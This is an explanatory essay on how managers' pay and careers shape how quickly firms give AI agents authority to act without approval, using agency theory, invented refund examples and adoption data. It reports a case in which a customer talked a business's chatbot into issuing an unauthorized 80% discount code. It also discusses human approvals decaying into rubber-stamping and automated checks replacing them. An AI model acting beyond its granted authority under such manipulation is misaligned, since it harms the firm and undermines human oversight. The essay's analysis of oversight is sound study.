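# How managers' incentives affect the speed at which firms give authority to AI agents

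## AI agents, authority and the managers who grant it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as changing code or issuing refunds, rather than only answering questions. A firm that installs one must decide which actions it may take without a person approving each one. These actions make up the agent's delegated authority. Managers set its limits, and they have budgets to meet, bonuses to earn and careers to protect. Economists have studied how managers' pay and promotion shape their decisions since the 1970s. A newer question is whether those incentives lead firms to give AI agents authority faster, or in some cases slower, than serves the firm or the public.

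Definitions of an AI agent vary in strictness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use that AI developer's products, includes any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also requires the AI model to direct the sequence of steps and recognise when the job is finished. A simple chatbot meets neither definition. If a customer asks about a refund, it recites the refund policy, while an agent looks up the order, compares it with the policy and sends the money.

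### A ladder of delegated authority

OpenAI lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents, because it involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. A hypothetical retailer with 12,000 refund requests a month could give its agent any of four levels of authority.

| Rung | What the agent does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Reads the request and recommends an answer | A clerk decides and makes the payment |
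| Acts after approval | Prepares the payment and waits | A clerk approves or rejects each payment |
| Acts and reports | Pays at once and logs the payment | A clerk reads the log later and tries to recover mistaken payments |
| Acts unreviewed | Pays at once | Nobody looks at individual refunds |

The step from the second rung to the third matters most for the retailer's money, because after it a clerk can no longer stop a wrong refund and the firm has to get the money back from the customer.

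Scales like the one in the table are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and notes that the regulation of self-driving cars is now based on similar levels. The four levels in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) are close to those in the table. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Level numbers do not correspond across scales, and level names can also differ in meaning. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which the "consultant" is the software rather than the user.

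Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow job. The translation company DeepL, for example, sells an agent that checks a customer's subscription against the refund policy and then processes the refund. The team using the agent chooses whether it pauses for human approval first. They can remove that pause in an afternoon, which gives the agent more autonomy without changing what the software can do.

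A firm can also give an agent different levels of authority for different transactions. The retailer might let its agent pay refunds under $20 without review, log those up to $200 and wait for a clerk to approve anything larger. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes this kind of graduated authority, with caps on transaction value and compulsory oversight for agents that have not yet earned trust. OpenAI also advises human oversight of large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

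Whether a climb is fast or slow depends on how the firm gains that confidence. For safety purposes, a firm's speed is how quickly it climbs relative to how much it tests, regardless of how many months the climb takes. A retailer that reaches the third rung in two months after rechecking thousands of refunds has moved more cautiously than one that gets there in a year without rechecking any. The second retailer has delegated early, meaning that it gave the agent authority before finding out whether the agent could use it safely.

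Confirming that errors are rare can take a lot of staff time. Suppose clerks recheck 300 randomly chosen refunds and find no mistakes. By a rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 12,000 refunds a month, that would mean 120 wrong payments. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 checks with no mistakes, which at five minutes each is about a week's work for six clerks.

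Random checks also reveal little about customers who set out to trick the software. Hinojosa recounts a case in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, known only from a social media post, in which a customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot into increasingly large discounts. The chatbot, which the business had never authorized to grant discounts, eventually generated a working code for 80% off, and the customer used it on an order worth thousands of pounds.

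Delay also costs money. If the tests come out well and the retailer still makes customers wait for a clerk, it pays wages for a check that catches almost nothing. Anthropic concluded from its usage data that people give its models less latitude than the models can handle. Anthropic gains when customers use its agents more, but its conclusion could still be right.

### Who decides

OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes an agent as operating "within guardrails set by humans". In a large firm, several people with different concerns set those guardrails. The board of directors approves the strategy and the overall level of risk but rarely discusses details such as refunds. It sets the chief executive's pay and answers to shareholders, who look mainly at returns. The chief executive, who is judged on earnings and the share price, turns the strategy into a target,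 such as handling half of all customer requests without staff by December. The head of customer service picks the product and the date on which clerks stop approving payments. That manager's annual review will cover cost per request, waiting time and the size of the team.

An engineer then sets the agent's actual limits, including the systems it can reach, the largest refund it can pay and the actions that make it pause. OpenAI advises teams to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether an action is reversible and how much money it involves. It suggests using these ratings to trigger a pause or a handover to a person. A rating that an engineer assigns in a few minutes can therefore determine which refunds a clerk sees. Engineers mostly earn credit for shipping on time and keeping systems running.

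Suppliers also influence how much authority firms give to AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions of the company's coding agent, on several of its plans, would no longer ask the user to approve each action and would instead rely on an automated check to block risky ones. This change gave the agent more authority in teams that had not chosen a default. Administrators can set their own default for a whole organisation, and one customer, Garner Health, used that control to make automatic mode the default for all 550 employees.

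### The agency problem and the multitask problem

Few of the people in that chain own much of the company. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account of the consequences. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves handing over some decisions. (The agent in this literature is a person, such as a manager, not software.) If both parties look after their own interests, the manager will not always choose what the principal would have chosen.

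Suppose the head of customer service earns a bonus for cutting the cost per request this year. Letting the AI agent issue refunds without a clerk's approval from October would cut that cost immediately, and the wrong refunds would not appear in the finance department's figures until next year. Shareholders might do better if the firm finished its tests and waited until March, but the manager benefits from acting in October, provided the bonus is paid before the losses show.

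Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of such conflicts into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the manager spends on guarantees (bonding), and the loss that remains after both (residual loss). For the retailer, monitoring might be an audit team that rechecks a sample of refunds, and bonding might be a written promise by the head of service to keep payments under a cap. Since audits cost money, a sensible firm accepts some residual loss. Jensen and Meckling analysed only the conflict between owners and top managers, but they held that the problem exists at every level of management. There is a chain of at least four such relationships between a shareholder and a refund limit.

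Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why the obvious remedy, paying people for results, can misfire when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Their clearest example is a schoolteacher paid according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which no standardised test measures.

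Suppose a person divides effort between two tasks, and the burden of the work depends only on the total effort. If the employer pays for the first task and cannot measure the second, moving an hour from the second to the first raises the person's pay without adding to the burden. The person therefore puts all the effort into the first task, and a bigger bonus does not bring any of it back to the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the activities competing with it get harder to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes the best contract.

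In customer service, a dashboard shows the savings from a refund agent every week, but nothing records the errors that careful testing prevented. A manager with a bonus tied to the savings has a reason to take clerks off rechecking. The all-or-nothing outcome comes from the simple version of the model, and professional pride or fear of blame will keep most managers doing some testing that nobody rewards. It is harder to dispute that the bonus pushes them to test less. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies other than pay. An employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or restrict what the jobholder may do. The retailer could have a separate team test the agent, and bar the head of service from raising the refund cap alone.

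### Formal and real authority

On the second rung of the ladder, a clerk approves every payment, but human control may be weaker than it looks. The clerk can have formal authority, which is the right to decide, without real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Aghion and Tirole (1997) introduced this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. For example, a thesis examiner who gets involved only when the thesis is finished has the right to reject it but usually has to accept it.

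In their model a superior learns enough to judge a decision with probability $E$, and a subordinate does so with probability $e$. When the superior keeps formal authority, her expected payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$B$ is the value to the superior of her own best choice, and $g_P(E)$ is the disutility of becoming informed. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of $B$ she can expect when the subordinate's favourite option goes through. The first term covers cases in which she is informed and chooses for herself, and the second covers cases in which she is uninformed and approves whatever the subordinate proposes. As long as $\alpha$ is above zero, approving blindly is better for her than guessing, so a rational superior rubber-stamps even if she isn't lazy.

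If one clerk must approve the retailer's refunds, about 600 each working day, an eight-hour shift allows 48 seconds for each. A careful check takes five minutes, so the clerk can examine at most 96 and must approve the rest unchecked, which limits $E$ to 0.16. If the software always has a proposal ready ($e = 1$), it effectively decides 504 refunds a day, although the clerk formally approves each one. If the clerk examined none, the payoff would fall to $\alpha B$, which the retailer could get without paying a clerk.

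Aghion and Tirole's model applies only partly to AI agents. They wrote about people, and part of their case for delegating is that a subordinate shows more initiative when nobody can overrule him, which is not a concern with software. Their argument about information still applies, with $\alpha$ standing for how closely the agent's proposals match what the firm would want. Park (2026) applies it to AI advice for executives in *Behavioural feasible set*, a Bank for International Settlements paper. In Park's account, a system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

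Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so the rate alone proves little. In a more informative controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% overall. Anthropic published the study to justify dropping the prompts, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. Still, the decline within a session fits Aghion and Tirole's account of overload. The result also complicates the ladder, because an agent that acts alone under a good automated check may be safer than one whose every action a tired person approves. Claude Code users do look harder at bigger decisions,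 rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval.

Rubber-stamping also makes a firm's approval records less reliable as evidence for its next step. A retailer thinking of moving from the second rung to the third will consult those records. If clerks approved 97% of refunds, the agent may have been right 97 times in 100, or the clerks may have stopped reading. The retailer can find out only by independently rechecking a random sample, and a manager with a savings target has little reason to order that. When something goes wrong, the clerk's name is on the payment. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who lacks meaningful control and is there to absorb the liability.

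### Why authority is hard to take back

An engineer can restore the approval step as quickly as it was removed, but a firm needs longer to rebuild a skilled staff. Tomašev and colleagues warn that staff who no longer handle routine cases lose the skill to judge difficult ones, a problem that Bainbridge described in 1983 as a paradox of automation. Junior staff learn their trade through the simple, repetitive tasks that firms hand to agents first. Tomašev and colleagues argue from earlier research on automation and offer no measurements for AI agents.

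Checking the retailer's 12,000 refunds a month with care takes 1,000 hours, the work of about six full-time clerks. If the firm has kept only one of them when a serious fault appears, switching approval back on gives it little more than formal control until it has hired and trained five more. The six clerks could also have run the 3,000 checks in a week, before the retailer let most of them go. Had it waited, it would have paid their wages for each extra month, and it could have ended the delay at any time.

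## Why a manager's gain can differ from the firm's

An AI agent's authority is hard to take back, so a firm has good reason to widen it only as the evidence improves. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives a formula for doing this. The firm acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated process. The weight on the AI ranges from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on the AI's validated record and the risk involved, not on the AI's reported confidence. In Dixon's simulations, this policy did best across most levels of AI quality, but when the AI was persistently poor, the simpler rule of immediately returning to the validated process worked better.

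Nobody in Dixon's model has a bonus to earn. In a real firm, a manager decides when the evidence is good enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that incentive pay, the standard remedy for conflicts between owners and managers, has no purchase on software. Pay can therefore affect delegation only through the people who grant the authority. The argument that it makes them grant it too soon has four steps:

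1. Savings from delegation show early.
2. Failures are rare, and they come late.
3. Managers share in the savings more than in the losses.
4. Managers therefore delegate sooner than the firm should.

How soon the savings appear depends on the systems the firm already has. Removing an approval step from a system that already works can cut the wage bill within months. Connecting an agent to a twenty-year-old order system costs money long before it saves any, so a manager rewarded for short-term results may have a reason to delay it.

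Many failures are also common and show up early. If an agent refuses valid refunds, customers complain within days, and the head of customer service hears about it well before bonus season. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) attributes the clustering of early commercial AI in chat, images and short pieces of code to how quickly people can check such output. The claim about late failures better fits work that is harder to check. The paper's examples are code that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability, and an investment fund that earns steady returns by building up a risk nobody sees.

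Managers may also have more to lose than the argument assumes. A public failure can end a manager's career, and a manager who owns a lot of the company's shares bears part of the damage directly. But people can delegate too much even when no bonus encourages it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) studies AI that is reliable on some tasks and unreliable on similar ones. In its model, workers hand over too many tasks because doing so saves them effort, while the organisation bears the consequences of the errors.

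Even if the first three claims hold, managers may be unable to act on the incentives they describe. Owners who foresee the conflict can pay for monitoring, although the multitask problem limits how well it works. Owners also have less reason to pay for monitoring that protects others than for monitoring that protects themselves. The remaining harm depends on the sizes of the gains and losses.

### An invented example of early delegation

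Suppose a firm can let an agent act without approval now or spend a year testing it first. Testing would find and fix any serious fault, so the agent and the savings would be the same either way from the second year. Delegating now brings one extra year of savings, $S$ = $10m, and a chance $p$ = 10% of a serious failure. A failure would cost the firm $D$ = $150m and people outside it another $E$ = $100m, the external cost. The manager who decides gets $b$ = 1% of the savings as a bonus and would lose $L$ = $0.5m in pay and career prospects after a failure. These figures are invented.

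If each party cares only about its own average gain, delegating now pays under these conditions:

$$\text{Manager: } bS > pL \qquad \text{Firm: } S > pD \qquad \text{Society: } S > p(D+E)$$

| | Gain from delegating now | Expected loss | Net result | Gains only if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | $0.1m | $0.05m | +$0.05m | 20% |
| Firm | $10m | $15m | −$5m | 6.7% |
| Society | $10m | $25m | −$15m | 4% |

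The manager gains $50,000 on average from a decision that costs the firm $5m on average. Nine times out of ten, nothing goes wrong and the firm makes $10m, so a board that judges managers by results would usually reward this manager.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a similar split between a worker and an institution. The worker chooses how often to give a task to an AI and how carefully to check the output. Each side has its own benefit from success and loss from failure, so they have no reason to want the same amount of checking unless these stakes happen to align.

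In the invented example, the manager rejects the agent once $L$ exceeds $1m, because the possible loss is then larger than $bS/p$. That threshold applies only when the risk of failure is 10%. For the manager to agree with the firm at every level of risk, $L$ has to equal $bD$, or $1.5m, so that the manager bears 1% of the firm's losses and receives 1% of its savings. For the manager to agree with society, $L$ has to be $2.5m. A penalty can also be too large. With $L$ at $3m, the manager would reject an agent with a 3.5% chance of failure, although using it would gain the firm $4.75m and society $1.25m on average.

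The firm must also be able to impose the penalty. Suppose $L$ is $1.5m, but there is a 50% chance that the manager will have left, beyond the firm's reach, before the failure is discovered. The expected penalty after a failure is then $0.75m, and the manager again expects to gain from delegating early. Deferral (paying part of a bonus years later) and clawbacks (taking back pay already received) are meant to let the firm penalize managers even after they leave.

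Even if the manager's interests matched the firm's, outsiders would still be exposed to losses. If the chance of failure is 5%, the firm gains $2.5m on average from delegating now and society loses $2.5m. Liability law can change the firm's choice by making the firm pay for outsiders' losses, which moves $E$ into $D$. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to divide liability between the manufacturer, which chooses how accurate an AI adviser is, and the user, who chooses how much effort to put into an independent judgement.

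In practice, $p$ is the least reliable number in this calculation. Nobody knows it well before testing, and the board may get its estimate from the manager whose bonus depends on going ahead. If $p$ is really 10%, an estimate of 5% is enough to make early delegation look good for shareholders. The calculation also counts the whole $10m as a gain for society, which overstates the benefit unless the staff whose wages make up the savings quickly find equally valuable work.

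### When the same manager waits too long

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the firm has a thoroughly tested agent with a negligible chance of failure. Connecting it to the firm's systems costs $12m in year one, and the agent then saves $10m a year for five years. The firm gains $38m overall, or about $26m in year-one money at a 10% discount rate.

A manager with a one-year time horizon counts only the $12m. If the bonus is 1% of the year's result, approving the project costs the manager $120,000, and a successor collects the reward. The project is still $2m down at the end of year two and breaks even only during year three, so a manager who expects to leave before then does better by commissioning another study. This is short-termism, choosing an earlier gain over a larger later one. In Stein's model, it arises from managers' concern for the current share price.

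Whether a manager gives AI agents authority too fast or too slowly depends on which consequences arrive while the manager still has something at stake. If the savings arrive in that time and the losses don't, the manager moves too fast. If the costs arrive first and the savings come after the manager has left, the manager moves too slowly. If all of these arrive while the manager still has a stake, the manager moves too fast when their share of the losses is smaller than their share of the savings, and too slowly when it is larger.

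The same manager can approve too few good installations and too many careless ones. A manager who won't spend $12m on proper integration may still give a cheap, untested agent access through an existing staff account and claim the savings by December. Counting the agents in use would not reveal either mistake, because the count would not distinguish good installations from careless ones.

### Pressures that do not come from the pay contract

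Rewriting the manager's contract would not remove every reason to delegate too early or too late. Four theoretical models describe other reasons, which involve reputation, competition, the cost of checking, and the attention of the staff who work alongside the AI. Their results follow from stated assumptions, not from measurements of how firms delegate to AI agents.

Reputation can make managers copy one another. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Some managers are good judges with useful private information, while others receive only noise, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. The labour market rates each manager on the choice and its outcome. Good judges tend to see the same evidence, so disagreement between the managers is evidence that both are poor judges.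 The second manager therefore copies the first, even against her own information. This is rational for her, but it wastes information that others could have used.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that copying usually arises in this model even if good judges do not see the same evidence. An invented example with two retailers illustrates their reasoning. Letting AI agents pay refunds without approval will earn each retailer $10m if the technology suits the trade and lose it $20m if not. Everyone initially puts the chance that it does at 60%. Each head of customer service runs a private trial that gives the right answer 65% of the time. The first trial goes well, which raises the chance to about 74%, so the first manager delegates. The second trial goes badly, which cancels out the first and brings the chance back to 60%. At that chance, delegating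 costs the second retailer $2m on average. But its manager wants to look like a good judge, and delegating has a 60% chance of looking right, so she delegates, just as she would have if her trial had gone well.

If everyone had started at 40%, she would have copied a refusal just as readily. Herding can therefore slow a whole industry down as well as speed it up. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001), a review of this research, describes firms that delay for long periods and then suddenly rush to act together.

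Some evidence for the mechanism comes from outside AI. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares stock analysts who won awards with runners-up of similar ability, and its results fit a model in which people with high reputations herd less. The same model predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated, as it may be for managers who all learn about AI agents from the same few suppliers. However, an analyst's forecasts are much easier to score than a decision about refunds.

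Competition can push firms too far even when every manager serves the owners perfectly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a single sector of identical firms over one period, with fixed wages in the basic version. Each firm chooses the share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves wages, but the displaced worker then spends less on the sector's products. The firm keeps the whole saving, while the lost sales fall on all firms equally. Let $s$ be the saving per task, $\ell$ the sales lost per task, $N$ the number of firms and $k$ the rate at which further tasks get harder to automate. The share that each firm chooses and the share that would maximise their joint profit are

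$$a_{\text{own}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad a_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

as long as both lie between 0 and 1. In one of their illustrations there are seven firms, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. Each firm then automates 65% of its tasks, when 35% would be best for all of them. Owners lose along with workers. No firm gains by holding back alone, because it would give up its savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs, so an informal agreement to slow down would not last. A monopolist would bear all the lost sales itself and would choose the joint optimum.

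The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income in the sector that employs them. If they spend a tenth, the same formulas give 69% against 63%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a one-sector model understates the problem because layoffs in one sector also cut spending in others. They accept that firms would automate too little, rather than too much, if displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs. They also accept that too few workers have been displaced so far to detect the effect. Their model covers jobs and spending but not accidents. A firm can give an agent more authority without laying anyone off, or lay off staff whose work carried no serious risk.

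The extension to more productive AI is closer to what people usually mean by a race. If AI also raises output, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by automating more. When they all do, the gains in market share cancel out, but the extra automation remains. Better AI therefore widens the gap between how much each firm chooses to automate and how much would be best for all of them.

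The cost of checking gives shareholders themselves a reason to accept early delegation. Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of automation. In their model, the cost of verification equals the wage multiplied by the time a mistake takes to surface, divided by the experience of the people checking. All else equal, a task whose mistakes surface after a year costs 365 times as much to verify as one whose mistakes surface after a day. Firms automate a task when AI is cheaper than a worker, but verify the result only when the cost fits their budget. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone".

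A firm in that zone may rationally skip the check if it expects to lose less from a failure than the check would cost, which leaves other people bearing part of the risk. In the invented example of early delegation, suppose the year of testing also costs $6m in experts' time. Delegating now is then worth $16m to the firm, against an expected loss of $15m. Shareholders would want to skip the tests even if the manager were perfectly loyal, although the total expected damage, to the firm and others, is still $25m.

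Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to grow as routine work disappears, leaving fewer people with the experience to check AI's work. Firms could use AI to check AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems built alike may miss the same errors. Their model simply assumes that the penalty for these shared errors is large. The automated check that outperformed Anthropic's paid testers was tested on plainly dangerous commands, so its success is weak evidence about subtle errors that both systems might miss.

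Delegation can also change how hard people work. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to a firm with one employee and one AI. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability $q$, at no effort. The employee has to work to learn about the options and prefers a somewhat different one. Whoever lacks the final say can still make a recommendation, which the other adopts if it has found nothing itself. Let $v$ be what the employee gains when the preferred option goes through, and $\beta$ the fraction of $v$ the employee still gets from the AI's choice. If the cost of effort is half its square, the employee's chance of finding the answer is

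$$e_{\text{employee decides}} = v(1-\beta q) \qquad\qquad e_{\text{AI decides}} = v(1-q)$$

The employee tries less hard when the AI decides, because the effort matters only if the AI fails to find an answer. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". Effort also drops as the AI improves, whoever makes the final decision, so a firm may do better with a less reliable AI than the best one available to it. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

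Pilot projects can therefore mislead managers about the gain from giving the AI the final say. Take $v$ = 0.7, $q$ = 0.8 and $\beta$ = 0.5, and suppose the employee's preferred option is worth 90% of the best outcome to the firm. While the employee decides, the employee has a 42% chance of finding the answer and the firm gets about 84% of the best outcome. A manager who assumes that the employee will stay just as attentive would expect about 88% after giving the AI the final say. But the employee's chance drops to 14% and the firm gets about 83%, slightly less than before. In this model, the AI should still decide whenever $q$ is at least as high as the share of the best outcome that the firm gets from the employee's option, here 90%.

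In the basic version of the model, the AI either knows the best option or proposes nothing, so an inattentive employee misses opportunities but never lets a disaster through. Inattention does more harm when an agent can misread an order and act on it confidently. Suppose the company in the first invented example measures a 6% chance of failure while alert staff approve each action. Delegating then looks worthwhile, because it saves $10m against an expected loss of $9m. But if the staff stop checking once the agent acts alone, and the chance of failure rises to 10%, the expected loss becomes $15m.

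## How much authority firms have handed to agents

Most published figures on AI in business do not measure authority. Suppose the retailer's agent works on refund requests. A survey would count the retailer as a firm that uses agents, and a consultant might count tasks and find that the agent handles 70% of the requests. Neither figure shows how many refunds the agent pays without a clerk's approval, which could be all of them or none. A firm can even give an agent more work while reducing its authority. The retailer would do this if it added exchanges and late deliveries to the agent's work but went back to having a clerk approve every payment.

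### Firms that use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. The share has since risen, reaching 24.6% in early October and 25.0% at the start of November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the same census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated a much higher recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

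Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI. In the United States 78% did, compared with the census figure of 18% at about the same time.

Firm size probably explains much of that gap, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but account for 56% of employment. The Census Bureau's figure is a share of firms, most of which are tiny, while the American executive survey gives more weight to firms with more employees. In an economy of 99 firms with ten employees each and one with 1,000, if only the large firm uses AI, then 1% of firms use it but about half of all employees work at a firm that does.

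The wording of survey questions also affects reported AI use. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". Allen found that reported use in manufacturing more than doubled after the change. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and added new examples, but the national rate barely changed.

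None of these questions separates agents from other kinds of AI. The Census Bureau's examples of AI long included both "virtual agents" and voice recognition, so a firm whose agent pays refunds and a firm whose owner dictates letters to software would both have answered yes. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list that ranged from text generation to robotics and autonomous vehicles but did not include agents.

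Payment records avoid some of the problems with survey wording and are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The payments company Ramp had argued from its own spending data that the older census question missed most business use (*The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*). But Ramp's customers may be keener on technology than the average firm, and a subscription shows only that a firm is paying for the product.

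### Firms that use agents, and the work they give them

McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, asked about agents in a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%, and 41% of respondents reported no use of agents.

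The questionnaire defined agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out multiple steps of a task on their own. Because this definition is based on capability, it would cover an agent that could pay refunds alone but must wait for a clerk's approval each time, as well as one that pays them without approval. "Scaling" measures how widely agents are used, and a firm can extend an agent to forty offices without giving it more authority in any of them.

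Agents are also less widespread within firms than the headline figure suggests. No more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function. The big exception is software engineering in the technology industry, where 31% of respondents reported scaling them, about three times the share for all industries.

The best evidence on which tasks firms give to AI covers AI in general rather than agents specifically. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses to extra census questions asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to augment tasks that people do. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. AI-related falls in employment were rarer still, at 2%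 of firms.

AI can augment a task without being supervised, so the answers don't establish that it mostly makes suggestions or acts only after approval, even though they give that impression. For example, an agent that answers customers overnight, when no clerk was ever on duty, adds to what the staff do but may act with nobody watching. The answers are also quickly becoming outdated, since the share of businesses using AI has grown by well over a third since the extra questions began.

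AI developers are among the fastest adopters, and they like to publish the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure is two years old, and the share is surely far higher now. AI's authority depends on the engineers' review rather than on the share. A company could have AI write nearly all of its code while engineers still approved every change, or it could drop the review while AI's share stayed the same.

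*ClickUp Cut 22% and Promised $1M Salary Bands* (Ellison, 2026) reports that the software company ClickUp runs 3,000 internal agents, about three for each employee left after its layoffs. That count doesn't show what the agents are allowed to do. The workload of one operations manager there, who oversees 37 agents, is more informative. If that manager did nothing else in an eight-hour day, each agent would get about 13 minutes. Unless the agents do very little, most of their actions must go unexamined, whatever the formal approval rules are.

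### Actions taken without approval

Some of the most direct evidence on how often agents act without approval comes from a supplier, Anthropic, which can see whether users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve each step or let it run. In data it published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Manual approval was the default, so these users had chosen to switch to automatic approval.

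Anthropic interprets the rise as a steady accumulation of trust, but it may partly reflect differences between users. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent work on its own.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. This is closer to the third rung of the ladder, where the agent acts and reports, than to the fourth, where nobody checks its work.

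In the longest 0.1% of turns, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Long unsupervised runs were therefore growing quickly but were still very unusual. The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the whole explanation. Users may have been giving the agent more latitude, or just bigger jobs.

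These figures probably overstate human control in one respect, because users who approve each step may do so without checking it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a commentary on Anthropic's data, cites an approval rate of 93%. Anthropic has reported a rate of 97% elsewhere.

The figures are also weak evidence about customer service or finance. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, whereas the retailer has to recover its money from a customer. In Claude Code, an individual programmer often decides how much authority to give the agent, and may have no budget or bonus that depends on the decision. Anthropic has made automatic mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so a further rise in actions taken without approval would partly reflect Anthropic's choice.

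The table places the main sources on the ladder by asking how little authority an AI system could have and still be counted.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result | Least authority that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | Businesses using any AI | 17–20% | None: voice recognition is enough |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms using any listed AI technology | 69% | None: drafting text is enough |
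| Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to February 2026 | AI-using firms where AI only augments tasks | 66% | None: suggesting is enough |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May to June 2026 | Respondents whose organisations are scaling agents | 40% large, 22% smaller | Acts after approval |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to early 2026 | Use of full automatic approval in a coding agent | About 20%, rising to over 40% | Acts and reports |

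### What executives say drives adoption

About 80% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations were using AI to improve efficiency. The small group that reported large profits from AI was more likely than the rest to be pursuing growth or innovation as well.

McKinsey published survey results for the objectives of efficiency, growth and innovation. These objectives don't capture pressure from the board, from investors or from a rival's announcement. A respondent could truthfully tick "efficiency" while acting mainly because the chief executive had promised it to shareholders. The survey therefore can't show how common such pressure is.

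Only 13% of respondents who use AI at work said it made them anxious about their career prospects. This is some evidence that managers aren't panicking, but the question is a poor test of the argument about incentives, because a manager may feel safe from being replaced by AI and still worry about being fired for adopting it too slowly.

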